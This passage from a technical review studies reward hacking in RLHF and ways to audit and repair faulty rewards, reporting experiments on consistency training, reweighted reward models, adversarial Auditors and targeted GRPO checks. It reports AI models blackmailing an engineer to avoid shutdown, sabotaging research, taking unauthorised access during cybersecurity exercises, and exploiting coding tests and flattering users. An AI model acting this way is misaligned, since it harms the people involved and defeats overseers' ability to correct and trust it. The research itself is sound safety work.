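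The two rows on credential misuse show that Mythos 5.1 had no recorded misuse on the old environments, but the classifier flagged about one episode in 230 across its full training mix, including attempts that the model abandoned or corrected. Anyone who kept using only the old set to compare models fairly would have concluded that the problem was gone.

### Safety training that fitted the test too closely

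A model can also behave badly in a new setting because its training covered nothing similar and its good behaviour did not generalise. This differs from exploitation of a corrected reward, in which the reward function still rewards the bad behaviour. In both cases, good results on the tested prompts can give false reassurance.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied such a failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios where the model acted as an agent with tools, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had used chat conversations without tools, which had been enough for earlier models because people mostly used them for chat. The team considered whether the rewards had encouraged the misconduct, but concluded that the lack of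 safety training with tools was largely responsible. One reason was that alignment kept improving during later reinforcement learning.

The obvious fix was to train on scenarios like those in the test. The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved on average across the three kinds of scenario.

| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
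| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasons for the behaviour | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of scenarios with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Chats advising users about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

For the second row, a language model selected transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Selecting them by their scores from Anthropic's preference model, the reward model used in RLHF, worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this reward model was poorly calibrated for such situations, as Claude was. If they are right, more optimisation against the same reward model would have been a poor remedy.

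Training on test-like scenarios lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test but not on a separate automated audit. The test became weaker evidence for much the same reason that a regression correction always passes the audit it was fitted to. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Because these models also differ in other ways, the experiments on Sonnet 4 are stronger evidence.

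The advice chats did generalise. They contain no tools, and the user, not the model, faces the dilemma, yet they matched the results of the largest test-like dataset with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on them also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the automated audit. Answer quality mattered a great deal. When the team skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

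Adding tool descriptions to chat-based safety training also substantially reduced misbehaviour in the agent scenarios, even though the tools were useless for the users' requests. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from documents and better safety data survived further reinforcement learning, which could have undone them.

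Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but an outside partner's configuration error had left it open. Broad audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. None of those audits had included an exercise that had no legitimate solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. In a later simulated version, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.

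The investigation found that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing the task. Adding more alignment training environments reduced this bias on a held-out evaluation. Anthropic thinks this may explain part of the newer models' improvement, but it did not find a single root cause.

### One method, opposite effects

*Consistency training* teaches a model to give similar answers across related prompts or repeated samples. It needs few human labels because the model's own outputs serve as the training signal. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested whether it also removes bad behaviour. They induced faults artificially in a controlled experiment, which allowed them to compare many runs, but the results may not apply to deployed models.

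In each run, the researchers fine-tuned one of seven open models to show one of four faults, applied one of seven consistency methods, and measured the fault again. The table gives the share of runs in which the fault became less common, then the average change in percentage points for two of the methods. Activation consistency trains the model to process a prompt the same way with and without a misleading cue. Output consistency trains it to give the same answer to both versions.

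| Induced fault | Runs with a decrease | Activation consistency | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on misleading correlations | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

A developer who tested only for reward hacking would consider either method a great success and miss the likely rise in sycophancy. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces stable behaviours and weakens erratic ones. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely.

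Several of the methods generate candidate answers and train on the best-scoring one. Africa and Mani prove that this selection makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to contain it, and less common if they are less likely to. In most of their experiments, the scores were barely related to the fault, so selection could not explain the main effects. Training on a single answer per prompt, without selection, still reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points but left sycophancy almost unchanged. Selecting or rewriting the answers therefore seems to contribute to the increase in sycophancy. When they selected answers with the Skywork reward model that Lamparth's team used for GRPO, reward hacking again fell and sycophancy rose.

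The effect also depended on the starting model. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions. Earlier work had found that the activation and output methods reduce sycophancy in ordinary models. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the answers the model learns to copy. An ordinary model usually answers honestly when the prompt contains no misleading cue, but their altered models were often sycophantic even then. This fits Lamparth's theoretical result that the same correction can help one reference policy and harm another.

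The training also increased compliance with harmful requests, which none of the four induced faults directly involved. On StrongREJECT, which tests for this compliance, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

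## Experiments: auditing and repairing the reward on the policy's own outputs

In several of these cases, developers found a faulty reward by looking at what the model wrote. Some researchers build this check into training by collecting fresh judgements of the policy's current outputs and updating the reward to match them. The audit distribution and the policy-induced distribution are then briefly the same. But the policy changes again with further training, and other people may want to train other policies on the repaired reward.

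### Refreshed and frozen reward models

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's comparisons of short video clips. They kept collecting comparisons of the current policy's behaviour throughout training. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start instead, the agents did badly. In Pong, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

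In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) showed that a shortage of data was not the only cause. They froze the finished reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. These models had learned from more comparisons than a reward model still in training, so the new agents should have had an easier task. But the agents did not do significantly better in any game, and they did much worse in three, where they found loopholes that raised the predicted reward without raising the score. When the reward model keeps learning, new comparisons can penalise a loophole once the policy starts using it often.

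McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2022) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model could produce a good policy when the two were trained together, yet fail to train a new policy from scratch. How badly it failed depended on the design of the reward model and the mix of behaviour in its data. Most earlier work had tested only the policy trained alongside the reward model, a test that cannot reveal this problem.

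### Why a repair may not work for the next policy

A strong exploit can hide a weaker one. Suppose two kinds of flawed response each occur once in a million under the reference policy, and the proxy overpays the first by $24\beta$ and the second by $20\beta$. By the exponential formula, the optimised policy produces the first kind 98.2% of the time and the second 1.8% of the time. An auditor who reads 20 of its responses has only a 30% chance of seeing the second kind. If they repair only the first flaw and train again, the second kind makes up 99.8% of the new policy's responses.

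A corrected reward can also pass its audit and still be exploited because training runs differ. Training reinforces only the responses it samples, so two runs with different random seeds can produce different exploits. Annotators who follow one run will correct that run's exploits but may miss those of another.

A reward model that learns alongside a policy only needs to be accurate about the policy's current behaviour. Early in training, it has to tell a bad attempt from a slightly better one, and later a good attempt from an excellent one. If most of its data come from the later stages, it may give poor guidance to a policy that has just started training.

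### Refitting the reward as the policy moves

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones. Their method starts with standard RLHF using PPO. After 100,000 training samples, they refit the reward model to the original comparisons of the starting model's responses, but give each comparison the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

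where $\pi_i$ is the current policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected responses. Comparisons of responses that the current policy is likely to write therefore count for more. The KL penalty then measures distance from the current policy instead of the starting model, and PPO continues.

The table gives the share of comparisons in which a large reward model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer. The same model supplied the training labels in place of human annotators.

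| Starting model and task | Standard training | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The whole procedure clearly helps, but the reweighting may contribute little. In a separate comparison with Pythia 1B, standard PPO won 59.6% of the time and the method with one refit won 68.6%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty without refitting the reward model reached 67.5%. The remaining 1.1-point difference comes from single runs and is smaller than the usual variation between seeds.

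Ackermann and colleagues also used very mild weights. Their theoretical error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, which can be enormous for text, so they raised the weights to the power 0.001. A comparison that the current policy is a million times less likely to produce than the starting model still keeps about 98.6% of its full weight.

Moving the reference point mainly lets the policy move further from the original one. At the exact optimum, two rounds with the same reward and a moved reference point are equivalent to one round with half the $\beta$. When Ackermann and colleagues tuned $\beta$ in standard PPO, performance improved but did not match that of the full method, so a weaker penalty probably does not fully explain the method's gains.

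Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, train a policy on a reward written by a designer. They then show an annotator pairs of episodes, one from that policy and one from a reference policy, and ask which is better. From these choices they learn a correction $g$, add it to the original reward, train the policy again, and repeat.

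When the proxy ranks an exploit above an episode from the reference policy, the correction can fix the ranking by lowering the exploit's score or raising the other episode's. Raising it is risky because the reference policy may be mediocre, and the new policy could learn to copy it. The training loss therefore has two extra terms. One keeps the correction near zero for both episodes when the proxy already ranked them correctly. The other keeps it near zero for the better episode when the proxy ranked them wrongly, so most of the change has to lower the worse episode's score. With an ordinary preference loss, the repaired reward overrated the reference policy's poor actions, and performance was lower and less stable.

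The team tested the method in four simulators, for traffic control, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and a small gardening game. In each, the repaired reward produced a better policy than the reference policy, even when the reference policy was random. Given the same number of comparisons, the method matched or beat learning a reward from scratch and other ways of repairing the proxy. But the team simulated the preferences by adding random noise to the known true reward, so the experiments did not test how well the method works with the systematic mistakes that people make.

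### Catching exploits while the policy trains

An alternative is to leave the reward model unchanged and look for responses that exploit it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this by training two models against each other. The *Hacker* is a language model trained to get high proxy rewards while avoiding detection. The *Auditor* is a small classifier that takes the reward model's internal representation of a response as input and estimates the probability $A$ that the response is genuine.

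The Auditor's genuine examples are the preferred responses in the original human comparisons. Its exploitative examples are Hacker responses selected for two properties: they score higher than the preferred response to the same prompt, and their internal representation differs from the rejected response in another direction than the preferred one does. The team then freezes the Auditor and trains a new policy with PPO on the reward

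$$\tilde R'(x,y) = \tilde R(x,y)\,A(x,y)^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ controls how severely the Auditor cuts the reward of suspicious responses. The formula assumes positive scores, because moving a negative score towards zero would reward the exploit.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The "retrained reward model" learned from the Hacker's responses in the usual way, without an Auditor.

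| | Before RLHF | Standard PPO | Retrained reward model | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Summary length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Exploiting the tests in coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Correct code on held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor removed most of the added sycophancy and length while keeping nearly all the gain in helpfulness. Exploitation in coding fell by about two thirds but was still almost five times as common as before RLHF. Because the genuine examples came from a dataset and the exploitative ones from the Hacker, the Auditor may have learned partly to recognise where a response came from. The new policy's results on held-out tests are therefore better evidence than the Auditor's classification accuracy.

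In this experiment, correcting one fault reduced two others rather than making them worse. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy cut average length from 347 tokens to 178 and exploitation in coding from 61.3% to 48.2%. Beigi and colleagues did not measure confidence or refusals, so the experiment does not test for the changes that worried Lamparth's team.

Some tasks have a reliable check that takes too many resources to run on every response. A coding task might use a few visible tests as a lightweight check and a full test suite as the reliable one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, study which responses to send to the reliable check during GRPO training, and what reward to give an exploit when the check detects it.

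Suppose a group contains 16 responses to one prompt. Four exploit the quick check and earn 3.5 points, while the other twelve fail and earn 0.5. The group average is 1.25, so GRPO reinforces the exploits, which are 2.25 points above it. Giving caught exploits 0.5, like any failure, would make all 16 rewards equal and leave GRPO with no training signal from the group. Li and colleagues instead reflect the reward around the failure score, which gives $2 \times 0.5 - 3.5 = -2.5$. The exploits are then 2.25 points below the new average, so GRPO discourages them as strongly as it had reinforced them.

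GRPO also reinforces an exploit more strongly when few responses in its group pass. After division by the standard deviation, the advantage of a passing response in a group of 16 is 3.75 if it is the only one that passes and 0.56 if twelve pass. The proposed rule therefore checks whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passing responses, until the budget runs out.

The team tested the rule on programming problems from LeetCode. They started from a Qwen3-4B model that already exploited the cheap check in 24% of responses and trained it for another 40 steps. In runs with a budget, the budget covered a third of the responses that passed the cheap check.

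| Responses sent to the expensive check | Reward for a caught exploit | Exploits in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% |
| Randomly chosen single responses | −2.5 | 46–56% |
| Randomly chosen groups | −2.5 | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | −2.5 | near 0% |
| Every passing response | 0.5 | 1–21% |
| Every passing response | −2.5 | near 0% |

Targeted checking worked in all three seeds with about half as many checks as random checking, because the budget shrank as exploits became rarer. Checking every response did not work reliably when caught exploits only received the failure score. Targeted checking also needs a large enough budget, since it failed when it could check only 10% of passing responses.

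Li and colleagues could often predict these results before training. On about 1,000 prompts, they added up how strongly GRPO would still push the starting policy towards its exploits under each rule. The sign of this total predicted whether training would suppress exploitation in 33 of 39 runs. They had registered 16 of these predictions in advance, and 13 of those were correct. The size of the total was less informative than its sign, and one rule that looked better by size did worse in training.

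### Did the repaired rewards work for new policies?

The strictest test is to freeze the finished reward and use it to train a policy that was not involved in the repair. The four methods differ in how close their evidence comes to this test.

| Method | Policy whose results the researchers report | New policy trained on the finished reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ackermann: reweighted comparisons | The policy that trained through every refit | Not in the main comparisons |
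| Hatgis-Kessell: learned correction | The policy from each round of repair, and later new policies | Yes |
| Beigi: Hacker and Auditor | A new policy trained with the frozen Auditor | Yes |
| Li: targeted checks | A policy that already exploited the reward, trained for 40 more steps | No |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran this test because of McKinney's findings. They trained new policies with different seeds on the repaired rewards, and in the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators these policies came close to the best achievable performance. When they trained for longer than they had during the repair, performance stayed the same in the traffic simulator and improved in the pandemic one, but eventually deteriorated in the insulin one. A successful repair is therefore known to work only for about as much optimisation as it has been tested with, and they recommend training a new policy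 for the same number of steps as the repair used.

Beigi and colleagues also measured a new policy that started from the original model rather than the Hacker. They kept the Auditor frozen because it had already faced an opponent trained to evade it. This argument is reasonable, but that opponent optimised a different reward. They could test this argument by training a second Hacker against the frozen, Auditor-adjusted reward to see whether it finds new exploits.

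The test for Ackermann's method would be to train the original model on the last reward model. That reward model is fitted to a much later policy's outputs, so it might be less accurate at the start of the new run. But the weights were mild, so this may not matter much.

The question applies differently to Li and colleagues' method, because its checks run throughout training and don't produce a finished reward that can be reused. A developer would have to keep running checks for each new policy. It would still be useful to know whether targeted checks can prevent exploitation in a policy that has not yet learned it, and whether the exploits return after the checks stop.

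### A test protocol for corrections

Lamparth and colleagues propose a set of tests for anyone who claims to have corrected a reward. The tests mainly involve training one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then comparing the two policies' true reward and off-target features. Their second theorem shows that exact measurements of these would be enough to classify the outcome.

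| Step | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Optimise briefly against both rewards | True reward falls even though audit scores improve |
| Use at least two reference policies from different model families | The correction helps one starting model and harms another |
| Fit the correction on at least two audit distributions | Its size or direction depends on the audit data |
| Track off-target features in the new responses | The policy becomes more confident, flattering or heavily formatted |
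| Report the spread of reward scores before and after | The correction changes how hard training optimises |
| Vary the strength of the correction | The target is right but the correction is too strong |
| Measure quality with a judge independent of the reward | The apparent gain comes from a mistake in the reward |

Training a policy can also reveal an improvement that an audit misses. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Shen and others in which additional training changed a reward model's accuracy on preference tests by at most one percentage point, but human raters found the resulting PPO policy more useful, by 57.8% to 50.9%. This was a single run, but a developer who relied on the accuracy tests would probably have abandoned the change.

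Varying the strength of a failed correction can show whether it overcorrected a real flaw or targeted something that wasn't a flaw. Suppose length is measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, the proxy reward is one point per unit of length, and $\beta = 1$. The optimised policy then has an average length of 1. Suppose the true reward is highest at a length of 0.7 and falls by the square of the distance from it. Removing the whole length bonus reduces the average length to 0 and lowers average true reward by 0.40, while removing 30% of it reduces the average length to 0.7 and raises average true reward by 0.09. In this case, the developer has found a real flaw and overcorrected it. If true reward instead increased steadily with length, the correction would do harm at every strength, and the developer should look for a different one.

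Lamparth's GRPO experiment varied the length penalty in this way, but with only one reference policy. It also cannot identify the best penalty strength, because its accuracy tests could detect only the drawbacks of shorter answers.

Developers often correct the reward for several features. By the lemma on regression coefficients, the order of the corrections doesn't matter if each one is linear and developers calculate all the coefficients from the original reward on one audit distribution. The order can matter if they refit after each correction or use a nonlinear method, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend stating which procedure was used and reporting both results when they differ.

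### What the protocol can miss

Developers can measure only the features they have listed, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend claiming only that a correction caused no substitution within the measured set. They suggest using automated searches to find more candidate features, but nobody would have thought to list goblins. The same problem can occur with a familiar feature such as length. Li and colleagues based their decisions on exploitation and correctness, and these measures did not show that some of their methods also made responses much longer. Reading a random sample of responses can help, since a reader may notice features that no one chose to measure.

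More labels can compensate for a judge's random errors, but not for an error that it shares with the reward. Suppose a judge adds 0.3 points for each unit of confidence. If a correction lowers true quality by 0.1 and raises confidence by 0.5, the judge's score will rise by 0.05, however many responses it scores. In Mahmoud's rubric experiment, the effect was large enough to reverse the result, as the same panel preferred the trained policy when judging with the rubric and the starting policy when judging without it. Li's method also depends on the expensive check being right. If that check misses a kind of error, training will push the policy towards it.

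Testing a correction on two reference policies is better than testing it on one, but two is still a small sample. If two reference policies were chosen at random and the correction helped both, the result would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a correction that fails for up to 78% of reference policies. Ten successes out of ten would lower that limit to 26%. This uncertainty matters mainly to people who publish reward models for others to use.

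The number of training runs also grows quickly. With two reference policies, two audit distributions and three strengths, a developer needs 12 runs on corrected rewards and two on the original. Running each with four seeds brings the total to 56. Detecting a loss of a quarter of a standard deviation takes about 250 labelled responses from each policy, so the 14 policies from a single seed require about 3,500. Developers could use best-of-N to eliminate the worst corrected rewards before training, although it applies much weaker optimisation than training.

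Short tests use less compute but can end before the failure begins. In one of Li's runs, a small budget with a very heavy penalty cut exploitation to 2.0% after about 20 steps. A developer who stopped there would have called this a success, but exploitation was back up to 10.2% by the end of the 40 steps and reached 44.9% ten steps into a continuation. Beigi and colleagues found that the timing also depends on the exploit. In coding, true performance collapsed soon after the policy discovered how to exploit the tests, but with sycophancy it rose with the proxy for a long time before the two diverged. A test should therefore last at least as long as the planned training run, or developers should keep measuring the same quantities during that run.

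Each repair also changes the reward and can expose a flaw that a stronger exploit had hidden, so developers need to test again. If they use the results to adjust the correction, they gradually fit it to the test. A final test would be fairer with new prompts, new seeds and a judge that played no part in the adjustments.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that this cycle can stop when a further round of repair leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because that policy is then at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that annotators make no mistakes, judge each episode by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour, and compare every episode the policy can produce with every episode from the reference policy. Nobody can make all these comparisons for a language model, but its developers can report how many new responses they examined after the last repair without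 finding another exploit.
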